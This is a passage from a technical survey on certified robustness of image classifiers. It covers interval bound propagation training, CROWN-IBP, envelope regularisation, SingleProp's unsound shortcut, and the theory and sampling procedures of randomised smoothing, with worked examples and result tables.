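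For training, Gowal and colleagues combine the final ranges into a list of worst-case scores, in which the correct class has its lower limit and every other class has its upper limit. If the correct score ranges from 2 to 4 and a rival's from 1 to 3, the loss uses 2 and 3, whether or not any single input produces both. The full training loss is

κ · loss(ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · loss(worst-case scores),

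where κ sets the balance between fitting the data and keeping the bound low. With λ = 1 − κ, this is the ordinary loss plus λ times a penalty, namely the amount by which the worst-case loss exceeds the ordinary one.

Gowal and colleagues merge the subtraction of the rival's score from the correct score into the last layer, which recovers a little of the information lost when the scores are bounded separately. Suppose the correct score is 2h and the rival's is h, where h is between 0 and 1. With separate bounds, the correct score is at least 0 and the rival's is at most 1, so the margin is only guaranteed to be at least −1. Subtracting first gives a margin of h, which is never negative. On their smallest MNIST network at ε = 0.4, this change reduced the median certified error from 25.7% to 24.9%.

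Because IBP needs little computation, they could train much larger networks. Their largest CIFAR-10 network had 230,000 hidden units, compared with 500 in Raghunathan and colleagues' network, and they could not run a later, faster version of Wong and Kolter's method at that size. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, they reduced the best certified error from 19.3% to 8.05%. They also trained a network on ImageNet photographs scaled down to 64×64 pixels. Its certified error at ε = 1/255 was 93.9%, which is poor but better than the 99.9% error of random guessing among a thousand classes. The linear method still did better on CIFAR-10 at the small radius of 2/255, with a best certified error of 46.1% compared with 50.0% for IBP.

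An exact verifier barely improved on IBP's bound for most of these networks. The 8.05% comes from the exact verifier, and IBP's bound on the same network was 8.21%. Training evidently produced a network on which IBP's crude bound is nearly exact.

Gowal and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 32.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They told Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, 2019) that this result had required an additional loss on PGD examples. Without that loss, certified accuracy was 27.1%.

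### Raising ε and the penalty gradually

IBP training fails if it starts at the full radius. Gowal and colleagues found that on MNIST at ε = 0.4, no network trained this way exceeded 11.35% accuracy, which is the accuracy of labelling every test image "1". Training fails because the ranges widen from layer to layer. In the small network, the radius doubles at each layer, from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.4, and ten such layers would multiply it by about a thousand. The worst-case scores of an untrained deep network are therefore too extreme to give the optimiser a useful training signal.

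The remedy is to begin with ordinary training at ε = 0 and raise ε slowly, so that the network can adapt while its ranges are still narrow. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps, keeping ε at zero for the first 5,000 and raising it linearly over the next 50,000. While raising ε, they lowered κ from 1 to either 0.5 or 0, whichever worked better, so the weight of the worst-case loss rose along with the radius. They also found that training at a larger radius than the one used for testing helped. They trained their best MNIST network for ε = 0.3 at 0.4, and on CIFAR-10 they used a training radius 10% larger than the test radius.

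These schedules made IBP slow to train and hard to tune, even though each step took little computation. In their comparison of such methods, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note that Gowal and colleagues needed hundreds of passes through the data just to raise ε. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened this phase with special starting weights, an additional regulariser and layers that normalise the units' values.

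### CROWN-IBP

Zhang and colleagues addressed the same instability by using a tighter bound early in training. Most of the computation in a linear bound goes into finding l and u for the hidden units, which takes a backward pass for each unit. Their method, CROWN-IBP, gets these limits from IBP and runs the backward pass only from the outputs. With ten classes, this takes about ten times the computation of an ordinary pass, however many hidden units there are.

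The backward pass comes from CROWN, an earlier verifier by some of the same researchers. It differs from Wong and Kolter's in the line below an unstable ReLU. CROWN uses a slope of 1 if u is greater than the absolute value of l, and a slope of 0 otherwise, which leaves the smaller gap between the line and the ReLU. In a network with one hidden layer, IBP's limits are exact for the hidden units, because each depends directly on the input. At (1, 0), CROWN-IBP therefore gives the exact range [−0.2, 0.2] for the small network. In deeper networks, IBP's limits are too wide in the later layers, which makes the triangles there larger than necessary.

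The training loss uses a mixture of the two lower limits on each margin,

(1 − β) · (limit from IBP) + β · (limit from CROWN-IBP).

A weighted average of two valid lower limits is also a valid lower limit, so the loss remains an upper bound on the worst case. In most experiments, Zhang and colleagues lowered β from 1 to 0 while they raised ε, so the networks finished training on IBP alone and the linear bound served only to get them safely through the early stages. They kept β at 1 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the tighter linear bound worked better throughout.

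Zhang and colleagues trained the same large network on CIFAR-10 with CROWN-IBP and with IBP, giving the ordinary loss no weight after the initial warm-up. At 8/255, CROWN-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 33.1% and a clean accuracy of 46.0%, compared with 28.8% and 40.6% for IBP. At 2/255, its certified accuracy was 54.0%, compared with 44.8% for IBP. They also trained 17 smaller architectures on CIFAR-10 and 18 on MNIST. When they raised ε quickly and gave the ordinary loss no weight, IBP failed to converge reliably on all of them.

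### Penalising the distance to an envelope

The methods so far check whether the margin stays positive throughout a ball of fixed radius ε. If this check fails, they certify nothing for that input, even at a smaller radius. *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization* (Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk, 2019) uses the same linear bounds but can certify a smaller radius in such cases. A linear lower bound on a margin is positive on one side of a flat boundary in input space. The boundaries for all the rival classes form an envelope around the input, and the part of the ball inside the envelope contains no adversarial examples. The smaller of ε and the distance from the input to the nearest boundary is therefore a valid certified radius.

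In the small network at (0.5, −0.5) with ε = 0.4, the linear bound is f ≤ −0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.4. Its right-hand side is −0.6 at the input but reaches 0.2 in the ball, so the usual test fails. However, the right-hand side rises by at most 2 per unit of ℓ∞ distance, so it stays negative up to a distance of 0.3, which is therefore a certified radius for the input.

Liu and colleagues penalise short distances with the term

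γ · Σ max(0, 1 − d/α),

which they sum over the few boundaries nearest to the input. Here d is negative if the input lies on the wrong side, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Once a boundary is farther away than α, it adds nothing, so training doesn't keep flattening the network around images that are already safe. In their most successful version, they measure the distances from a PGD example instead of the clean image, and also train on such examples.

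On a small CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, this version had a certified error of 47.9% and a clean error of 26.7%. A network of the same architecture trained by Wong and Kolter's method had a similar certified error (48.0%) but a higher clean error (39.3%). On MNIST, the envelope penalty gave slightly better results than CROWN-IBP at ε = 0.1 and 0.2, but slightly worse ones at 0.3 and 0.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that linear relaxations are accurate when few ReLUs are unstable, and that the loss becomes harder to minimise as the radius grows.

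### SingleProp's half-gap

An IBP training step computes three numbers for each unit: its ordinary value and the centre and radius of its range. The ordinary value and the centre are often close, so Boopathy and colleagues assume they are equal, which removes a third of the work.

Their derivation starts from a linear verifier that gives each unit a lower limit z_L and an upper limit z_U before activation. They define the half-gap as

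v = ½(z_U − z_L).

The verifier encloses the activation function σ between two lines, so that α_L z + β_L ≤ σ(z) ≤ α_U z + β_U. The activated value therefore lies between α_L z_L + β_L and α_U z_U + β_U. If m is the midpoint of the range, then z_L = m − v and z_U = m + v, and half the difference between these two expressions is

½(α_U + α_L)v + ½(β_U − β_L) + ½(α_U − α_L)m.

The next layer combines the units with its weights. Boopathy and colleagues add up the half-gaps using the absolute values of the weights, just as IBP does with its radii. This step can only overestimate the true gap, because it ignores the inputs that the units share. Finally, they replace the unknown midpoint m with z, the unit's value on the unaltered image, which they call its nominal value. The half-gap for the next layer is then

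v′ = |W| [ ½(α_U + α_L)v + ½(β_U − β_L) + ½(α_U − α_L)z ].

SingleProp takes the range of each unit to be from z − v to z + v. The half-gap v equals ε at the input, and one pass through the network gives its value for every other unit.

For a ReLU, the bracket's value depends on that range. If z − v and z + v have the same sign, SingleProp counts the unit as stable. The half-gap then passes through unchanged if the unit is on and becomes zero if it is off. If zero lies inside the range, the unit is unstable and the bracket's value depends on the choice of lines, for which Boopathy and colleagues tried two options.

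SingleProp-FastLin imitates Fast-Lin, a verifier equivalent to Wong and Kolter's for ReLU networks. Its two lines are parallel, with slope (z + v)/2v, and the bracket becomes

¾v + ½z − z²/(4v).

SingleProp-Zero keeps the same upper line but sets the lower line to 0. The bracket is then ½(z + v), which is half the unit's highest value. This variant approximates IBP, where an unstable ReLU's output also ranges from 0 to its highest value.

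In the small network at (1, 0), both ReLUs are stable. The half-gap goes from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.4, and SingleProp gives the same range as IBP, [−0.4, 0.4]. At (0.5, −0.5), the first ReLU has z = 0 and v = 0.2. SingleProp-Zero passes on a half-gap of 0.1 for the first unit and 0.2 for the second, so its upper bound on f is −1 + 0.3 = −0.7. IBP gives −0.6, and the true maximum is −0.8.

The training loss has the same form as IBP's. It adds to the ordinary loss λ times a penalty, which compares the loss on the ordinary scores with the loss when the correct class scores z − v and every other class z + v. Boopathy and colleagues raise ε on the schedule that Gowal and colleagues used. For λ they propose a rule that replaces hand-tuning. After each pass through the training data, they measure the ordinary loss L and the penalty R on held-out images and set

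λ = γL / ((1 + γ)L + R),

where γ is a constant. With γ = 1, an ordinary loss of 0.2 and a penalty of 1.6 give λ = 0.1. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, λ rises towards 0.5. The rule thus gives robustness little weight while the bound is still very loose, which protects clean accuracy. It raised certified accuracy at the target radius in every comparison except IBP on the small MNIST network.

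### A range that is too narrow

SingleProp is not a sound bound because of its assumption about the midpoint. Suppose a ReLU has a nominal input of 0.1 and a half-gap of 0.2, and its output goes to the next layer with weight 1. Its input ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, so its output ranges from 0 to 0.3. SingleProp-Zero correctly computes the output half-gap as ½(0.1 + 0.2) = 0.15, but it centres the range on the nominal output, 0.1, instead of the true midpoint, 0.15. The resulting interval, [−0.05, 0.25], excludes outputs between 0.25 and 0.3 that the ReLU can reach.

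If that output were a rival class's score and the correct class had a constant score of 0.27, SingleProp-Zero would give a lower bound of 0.02 on the margin. An attacker could reduce the margin to −0.03, so using SingleProp-Zero as a verifier would produce a false certificate. SingleProp-FastLin makes a smaller error here, with a half-gap of 0.1875 and a range of [−0.0875, 0.2875], which also excludes 0.3.

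SingleProp-Zero always underestimates the top of an unstable ReLU's range. The ReLU's nominal output is below the midpoint of its true range, so the top of the computed range is too low by half the difference between v and the absolute value of z. In a whole network, adding up the half-gaps produces an overestimate that counteracts this, which is why SingleProp-Zero's value of −0.7 in the earlier example was still above the true maximum. However, the overestimate is not guaranteed to exceed the underestimate.

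Boopathy and colleagues make two arguments in reply, one of them empirical. On small MNIST networks, they measured the distance between each unit's nominal value and the midpoint of its range, divided it by the width of the range and added up the results. The total averaged 0.003 for networks trained with SingleProp-Zero and 0.018 for those trained with IBP. The single unit in the one-ReLU example contributes 0.05/0.3, or about 0.17, so units like it must have been rare in the measured networks. But they took these measurements after training, so the results don't show how accurate the assumption was at the start.

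They also argue that training never certifies a new image, even when its bound is sound, so the finished network needs a separate verifier anyway. If that verifier is sound, an error in the training loss can make the network hard to certify but cannot produce a false certificate. The argument is correct about certificates, but SingleProp no longer guarantees that lowering its training loss also limits the worst-case loss on the training images.

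### Cost and results

An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. IBP adds two of each and SingleProp adds one of each, so IBP should take about three times as long as ordinary training and SingleProp about twice as long, though actual timings vary. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch for ordinary training and 3.5 seconds for IBP. The table combines their timings for several methods with Boopathy and colleagues' estimates for SingleProp and CROWN-IBP.

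| Training method | Cost relative to ordinary training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SingleProp | 2 | number of passes |
| IBP | 3 (2.3 when timed) | number of passes |
| Adversarial training, seven PGD steps | 5.7 | timing |
| CROWN-IBP | 27 | estimate |
| Linear bound with random projections | 80 | timing |

The last row refers to the faster version of Wong and Kolter's method, which estimates its bound from random projections. Kaulen and colleagues report that CROWN-IBP also requires less computation since then, because researchers found how to compute its loss without a separate bound for every margin.

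Boopathy and colleagues compared SingleProp with IBP on the same architectures, using SingleProp-Zero on MNIST and SingleProp-FastLin on CIFAR-10. They certified the finished networks with IBP as the verifier. The MNIST results are for ε = 0.3 and the CIFAR-10 results for 8/255:

| Network | IBP: clean | IBP: certified | SingleProp: clean | SingleProp: certified | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
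| MNIST, small | 96.2% | 84.8% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 1.58 |
| MNIST, medium | 97.2% | 88.6% | 97.5% | 86.1% | 2.12 |
| MNIST, wide | 98.5% | 89.4% | 97.0% | 87.6% | 1.65 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 36.5% | 26.0% | 37.8% | 24.5% | 2.07 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 46.8% | 25.7% | 44.4% | 21.9% | 2.02 |

SingleProp was faster and had lower certified accuracy every time. The smallest gaps in the table probably slightly understate the difference in accuracy. When Boopathy and colleagues repeated the small MNIST experiment five times, IBP averaged 84.0% and SingleProp 80.7%, a gap of more than three points instead of the two in the table. SingleProp's results also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points compared with 0.6 for IBP.

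Using IBP as the verifier favoured the IBP-trained networks. Boopathy and colleagues also certified two small CIFAR-10 networks with Fast-Lin on 100 random test images. At 8/255, the IBP-trained network's certified accuracy fell from 34% under IBP to 14% under Fast-Lin, while the SingleProp-FastLin network's fell only from 30% to 29%. The sample is small, but the difference is large and matches the pattern that Raghunathan and colleagues had found with the semidefinite and linear certificates. For the same reason, the results for other training methods are only weak evidence about robustness. With IBP as the verifier, the ordinarily trained MNIST networks had a certified accuracy of 0% even at ε = 0.05. A small adversarially trained network reached 12% at that radius and 0% at 0.1.

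The CIFAR-10 baseline was also weaker than it could have been. Gowal and colleagues had trained for 3,200 passes through the data in batches of 1,600 images. Boopathy and colleagues could not train for that long, so they trained both methods for 350 passes in batches of 50, a schedule with which Gowal and colleagues had reached a certified accuracy of 28.3%. IBP's 25.7% in the table is therefore well below the 32.0% that Gowal and colleagues reported for the full schedule, though some of that difference comes from the additional PGD loss and some from Gowal and colleagues' use of an exact verifier. On the short schedule, SingleProp roughly halved the training time and lost a few points of certified accuracy. The experiment did not test whether this trade-off would be similar on a longer schedule.

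These results date from 2021. IBP has lasted better than SingleProp's shortcut, and Kaulen and colleagues describe it as the basis of the best deterministic methods in 2026. Researchers still train on unsound estimates too. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), the leading methods now combine IBP with adversarial attacks in losses that are no longer upper bounds on the worst case.

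## Randomised smoothing: the theorem and the procedure

The certificates described so far are all calculated from a network's weights and units, and they are useful only if the network is small or its training kept the bound low. Cohen and colleagues argue that this approach will not work for large networks, because reasoning in any sophisticated way about their decision boundaries seems computationally infeasible. They leave the network unchanged and certify a different classifier built from it.

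Randomised smoothing starts from any ordinary classifier f, called the base classifier. To classify an input x, one adds random noise to many copies of x, runs f on each copy and returns the class that comes up most often. The noise is Gaussian, which means that every coordinate receives an independent random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g is therefore

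g(x) = the class c for which P( f(x + noise) = c ) is largest.

If x moves a short distance, the cloud of noisy copies around it hardly changes, so the share of the cloud that f assigns to each class hardly changes either, however erratic f is. The guarantee therefore needs no assumption about the architecture, size or training of f. The noise is also far larger than the perturbations it protects against. A 224×224 colour photograph has 150,528 coordinates, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a Euclidean length of about 194, while the certified radii at that σ are below 2. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the noise "drowns out" the attacker's changes.

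Randomised smoothing appeals to its supporters because the base classifier only has to be accurate on noisy images, which is an ordinary learning problem. But a neural network's vote shares cannot be computed exactly and must be estimated from samples, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

### Two earlier guarantees

Some researchers had already used votes over noisy copies as a defence, but Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) gave the first proof for it in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy requires a randomised computation on a database to give almost the same distribution of answers when one record changes, so that the answers reveal little about any single person. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records.

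In this framework, two numbers β and γ limit how much the distribution can change. For any class c and any two inputs x and x′ within the permitted distance,

P( f(x + noise) = c ) ≤ e^β · P( f(x′ + noise) = c ) + γ.

Suppose the leading class has a vote share of pA at x and the runner-up has pB. At x′ the leader's share is at least (pA − γ)/e^β, and the runner-up's is at most e^β·pB + γ. The leader therefore stays ahead if

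pA > e^(2β) · pB + (1 + e^β) · γ.

For Gaussian noise and β up to 1, a standard result gives σ = (‖δ‖/β) · √(2 ln(1.25/γ)), where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The certified radius is the largest ‖δ‖ for which some choice of β and γ satisfies both conditions. (Lecuyer and colleagues averaged the network's scores instead of counting votes, but the argument is the same.)

They also produced the first certified classifier for ImageNet. They added the noise inside a small auto-encoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and placed the auto-encoder in front of an existing classifier, Inception-v3. The combined network had a certified accuracy of about 60% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, and its clean accuracy was 8.5 points below Inception-v3's 77.5%.

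Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, obtained a larger radius for the same classifier. They used the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which comes in a version for every order a > 1. For the noise clouds around x and x + δ, it equals a‖δ‖²/2σ². Running both clouds through the same classifier cannot increase it. Li and colleagues proved that the leading class can change only if the two distributions of votes differ by at least

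−log( 1 − pA − pB + 2M ), where M = ( ½(pA^(1−a) + pB^(1−a)) )^(1/(1−a)).

A perturbation δ therefore cannot change the prediction if a‖δ‖²/2σ² is below this amount for at least one order a, and the certificate uses the order that gives the largest radius.

Cohen and colleagues then found the largest radius that the vote shares alone can justify. The table compares the three formulas for two classes, with radii in multiples of σ:

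| Vote shares | Lecuyer and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.55 | 1.91 | 2.33 |

### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues proved that if the leading class has a vote share of at least pA at x, and every other class has at most pB, then g returns the leading class for every perturbation with a Euclidean length below

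R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) ).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.841) = 1, Φ⁻¹(0.977) = 2 and Φ⁻¹(0.9987) = 3. Probabilities below one half give negative numbers, and Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p).

With two classes, pB is 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). If σ = 0.5 and 97.7% of the noisy copies agree, the radius is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The radius grows without limit as pA approaches 1. This is reasonable because Gaussian noise can reach any point in the input space, so pA can equal 1 only if f returns the same class almost everywhere.

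### Why the worst classifier is a half-space

In the two-class proof, we fix a perturbation δ and compare the noise distributions centred at x and x + δ. We know only that f returns class A on a region with probability at least pA under the first distribution. The smoothed classifier still returns A at x + δ if that region has probability greater than 1/2 under the second. We therefore look for the worst case, a region with probability pA under the first distribution and the lowest possible probability under the second.

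At any point z, the density of the second cloud divided by the density of the first is

exp( δ · (z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/2σ² ).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. Points far in the opposite direction have the lowest ratio, so they add the least of the second cloud for a given share of the first. The worst region therefore consists of the points with the lowest ratios, up to a share pA of the first cloud. These points form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Any other region with the same share of the first cloud leaves out some of these points and includes others with a higher ratio, so it cannot contain less of the second cloud. This is the argument of the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, which identifies the best test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample.

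The rest is a calculation in one dimension. Measured from x in units of σ, the flat boundary lies at Φ⁻¹(pA). Moving the cloud by δ brings its centre closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖/σ, so the vote share of A at x + δ is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

A's worst-case share of the votes is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 1 and pA = 0.9, the boundary is 1.28 from x. A perturbation of length 0.5 leaves A with at least 78% of the votes, and one of length 1 leaves it with at least 61%. At length 1.28 the worst case is an even split, so the guarantee ends there.

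With more than two classes, the worst classifier has a second half-space on the far side, where it returns the runner-up. The perturbation moves the cloud towards this half-space, so the runner-up's share rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). Setting the top class's share equal to the runner-up's gives the general formula for R.

### A proof from the rate of change

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman et al., 2019) derives the same radius by bounding how fast the vote shares can change. Let h be any function with values between 0 and 1, such as the function that is 1 where f returns class A and 0 elsewhere. Let ĥ(x) be the average of h over the noise around x, which in this example is the vote share of A. The paper shows that Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ, meaning that it changes by at most 1/σ per unit of Euclidean distance.

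To see why, take σ = 1 and move x in some direction u of length 1. The rate at which ĥ changes is the average of h(x + Z) · (Z · u), where Z is the noise. Among all functions h with ĥ(x) = p, this rate is highest for the one that equals 1 at the points farthest in direction u and 0 elsewhere. Those points form the half-space from the first proof. The highest rate is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the height of the bell curve. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so by the chain rule Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) changes at a rate of at most 1.

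Applying Φ⁻¹ to vote shares of 90% and 10% gives 1.28 and −1.28, a gap of 2.56. If x moves by ‖δ‖, the higher value can fall and the lower value can rise by at most ‖δ‖/σ each. They cannot meet until ‖δ‖ reaches half the gap times σ, so the radius is 1.28σ.

The conversion with Φ⁻¹ is essential for certifying large radii. Salman and colleagues also prove a simpler limit on how fast the vote shares themselves can change, but because two shares can differ by at most 1, that limit cannot certify a radius above about 0.63σ. After the conversion, the gap between the converted shares has no upper bound.

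This version also applies to scores other than votes. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, extended the result of Cohen and colleagues to any scores between 0 and 1, and used it to certify saliency maps, which rate how much each pixel contributed to a decision. The ranking of two averaged ratings is guaranteed not to change within the same radius R, even though many pixels in a noisy copy can have high ratings at once, whereas each copy receives only one class label.

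### What tightness means

Cohen and colleagues also proved that their radius is tight. For every perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with exactly the vote shares pA and pB at x whose smoothed version no longer returns the leading class after that perturbation. The proof again uses the half-spaces to build a classifier that has the required shares and whose smoothed version changes its answer just beyond R. The theorem requires that pA + pB be at most 1. This condition is mild because, if the estimated limits add up to more, one can replace pB with 1 − pA and get a larger radius.

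The radius R is tight in the sense that no formula can certify a larger radius when the two vote shares are the only information about f. The smoothed version of a particular network may still be robust well beyond R.

For a two-class linear classifier the radius is exact. The earlier linear example had weights (2, −1, 0.5), a margin of 0.7 and a true ℓ2 radius of 0.31. Smoothing this classifier doesn't change any of its decisions, because more than half of an input's noisy copies fall on the same side of the boundary as the input. With σ = 0.25, about 88.9% of the noisy copies keep the original class, and 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.889) is again 0.31. A different σ would change the vote share but not the radius.

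At the other extreme, Cohen and colleagues describe a classifier whose certified radius is far smaller than its true one. The input is a single number, and f returns class B between −0.61 and 0.61 and class A everywhere else. With σ = 1, about 54% of the noisy copies of the input 0 fall outside that interval, so g returns A and the certified radius is 0.1. But B's share of the noisy copies is largest at the input 0, so g returns A for every input and the true radius is infinite. Adjusting the interval can make the certified radius arbitrarily small while the true radius stays infinite.

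More information about f can therefore justify a larger radius. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) adds the vote shares under a second noise distribution, which tightens the certificate. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) argues on theoretical grounds that using several noise distributions could remove known limitations of the method, though the calculations are hard for most kinds of noise. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead uses limits on how fast the classifier can change near the input.

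### PREDICT

The theorem is about exact vote shares, but in practice these can only be estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues give two procedures, one for classifying an input and another for certifying it.

PREDICT runs f on n noisy copies of x and counts the votes for the two most frequent classes. To test whether the lead could be due to chance, it calculates the probability that two equally likely classes would split those votes at least this unevenly. If that probability is at most α, PREDICT returns the leading class. Otherwise it abstains. The chance that it returns a class other than g(x) is at most α.

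With α = 0.001 and 100 copies that all fall into two classes, PREDICT abstains unless the split is at least 67 to 33. Larger samples allow it to decide closer votes. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of the images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that the smallest sample loses little accuracy. Going from 100 copies to 10,000 raised correct answers from 65% to 69% of the images, but it also raised wrong answers from 23% to 30%, because g was wrong on most of the images that PREDICT had left undecided.

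An attacker can exploit abstention. A perturbation slightly shorter than the true robust radius may leave the correct class with just over half of the votes, so g is still right but PREDICT usually abstains. Cohen and colleagues note that certifying a smaller radius, within which the correct class keeps a clear lead, could guard against this.

### CERTIFY

CERTIFY takes two separate samples:

1. It runs f on a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, and selects the most frequent class.
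2. It draws a large new sample, typically 100,000 copies, and counts how often f returns the selected class.
3. From this count it computes a lower limit on the true vote share, which is correct with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the limit is above one half, it returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). If not, it abstains.

The second sample has to be new because the limit in step 3 is valid only for a class chosen in advance. Suppose f returned one of ten classes uniformly at random. The count of the most frequent class in a sample would then overstate that class's true share of 10%. A new sample removes this bias. It also makes a wrong selection harmless in most cases, because a class whose true share is below one half gets a limit above one half with probability at most α.

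CERTIFY sets pB to 1 − pA instead of estimating the runner-up's share separately. Cohen and colleagues found that most of the remaining votes usually go to a single class, so this reduces the certified radius only slightly. The reduction is larger when the remaining votes are split among several classes. If the leader's exact share is 70% and three rivals have 10% each, the full formula gives a radius of 0.90σ and the shortcut gives 0.52σ. If the leader has 40% and six rivals have 10% each, the full formula gives 0.51σ, but CERTIFY would almost always abstain.

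It abstains more often than PREDICT for this reason. Salman and colleagues measured its abstention rate on CIFAR-10 for classifiers trained by Cohen and colleagues. The rate was 8.0% for the classifier with the highest certified accuracy at radius 0.25 and 29.5% for the one with the highest at radius 1.0.

The lower limit in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson limit, a standard tool for counts of successes and failures. If k of n copies agree, it is the smallest share p at which k or more agreeing copies would have a probability of at least α. When all n copies agree, that probability is pⁿ, so the limit is α^(1/n) and the radius is

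σ · Φ⁻¹( α^(1/n) ).

No other result from n copies can give a larger radius. With α = 0.001 the maximum is:

| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower limit on the vote share | Certified radius | Radius if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9993% | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

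Each tenfold increase in the sample size adds less to the maximum certifiable radius than the one before. This maximum applies even to a classifier that returns the same class for every input, whose true radius is infinite.

If 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree and σ = 0.5, the lower limit is about 98.9% and the radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15. This is about 40% smaller than the radius of 1.91 for a unanimous vote. More samples would hardly help, because the radius would still be only 1.16 if the share were known to be exactly 99%. The base classifier is therefore the main constraint on the radius unless the vote is nearly unanimous, when the number of samples matters more.

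*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) shows that the Clopper–Pearson limit is more conservative than necessary, especially near unanimity. If the true share is above α^(1/n), no sample can produce a limit that is too high, so the actual failure probability is zero instead of the permitted α. Voráček randomises the limit to use this unused allowance, and proves that no other valid limit is better. The original CERTIFY is still the usual reference point. *RRISE* (2026) describes CERTIFY's limit and radius as the standard procedure, with up to 100,000 copies of each ImageNet image.

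Small radii need far fewer copies. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) use 2,000 copies per ImageNet image, 50 to select the class and 1,950 for the certificate. With σ = 0.5, they report a certified accuracy of 56% at a radius of 0.14, where the lower limit only has to reach 61%.

### ImageNet in 2019 and the choice of σ

Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image classifier, on noisy ImageNet photographs at each of three noise levels. They then ran CERTIFY on 500 test images, with 100 copies for selection, 100,000 for estimation and α = 0.001. The table gives the clean accuracy of each smoothed classifier and its certified accuracy at five ℓ2 radii:

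| σ | Clean accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The paper's summary lists the 19% at radius 2.0 under σ = 0.5, which must be a misprint, since no certified radius at that noise level can exceed 1.91. Salman and colleagues improved on these figures within months by training the base classifier differently. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had made work on full-size ImageNet photographs.

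Cohen and colleagues also compared smoothing with a later version of Wong and Kolter's method on CIFAR-10, using ℓ2 radii. When both methods used the same small network, smoothing had higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii. With a 110-layer network, smoothing had higher certified accuracy at every radius. They attribute the small-network result to Wong and Kolter's training, which tends to set many of the network's weights to zero, whereas the base classifier in smoothing can use its full capacity. Unlike smoothing's certificates, however, Wong and Kolter's hold with certainty.

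The zeros in the ImageNet table come from the ceiling of 3.81σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.91 for σ = 0.5. Below the ceiling, σ has two opposing effects. The radius is proportional to σ, so more noise gives a larger radius for the same vote share. To certify a radius of 1.0, the lower limit on the vote share has to reach 97.7% with σ = 0.5 but only 84.1% with σ = 1.0. With σ = 0.25 it would have to reach 99.997%, which is higher than 100,000 copies can establish. But more noise also hides more of the image, so the base classifier makes more mistakes and the vote shares fall. In these experiments, increasing σ from 0.25 to 1.0 made radii up to 3.0 certifiable for some images and reduced clean accuracy from 67% to 44%.

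The best σ therefore depends on the target radius and on the resolution of the images. Cohen and colleagues show that a classifier for small images that works at noise level σ can be adapted to work at 2σ on images with twice the width and height. The adapted classifier replaces each 2×2 block of pixels with its average, which halves the standard deviation of the noise, and then runs the original classifier. The vote shares stay the same, so the certified radius doubles.

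## Training the classifier that will be smoothed

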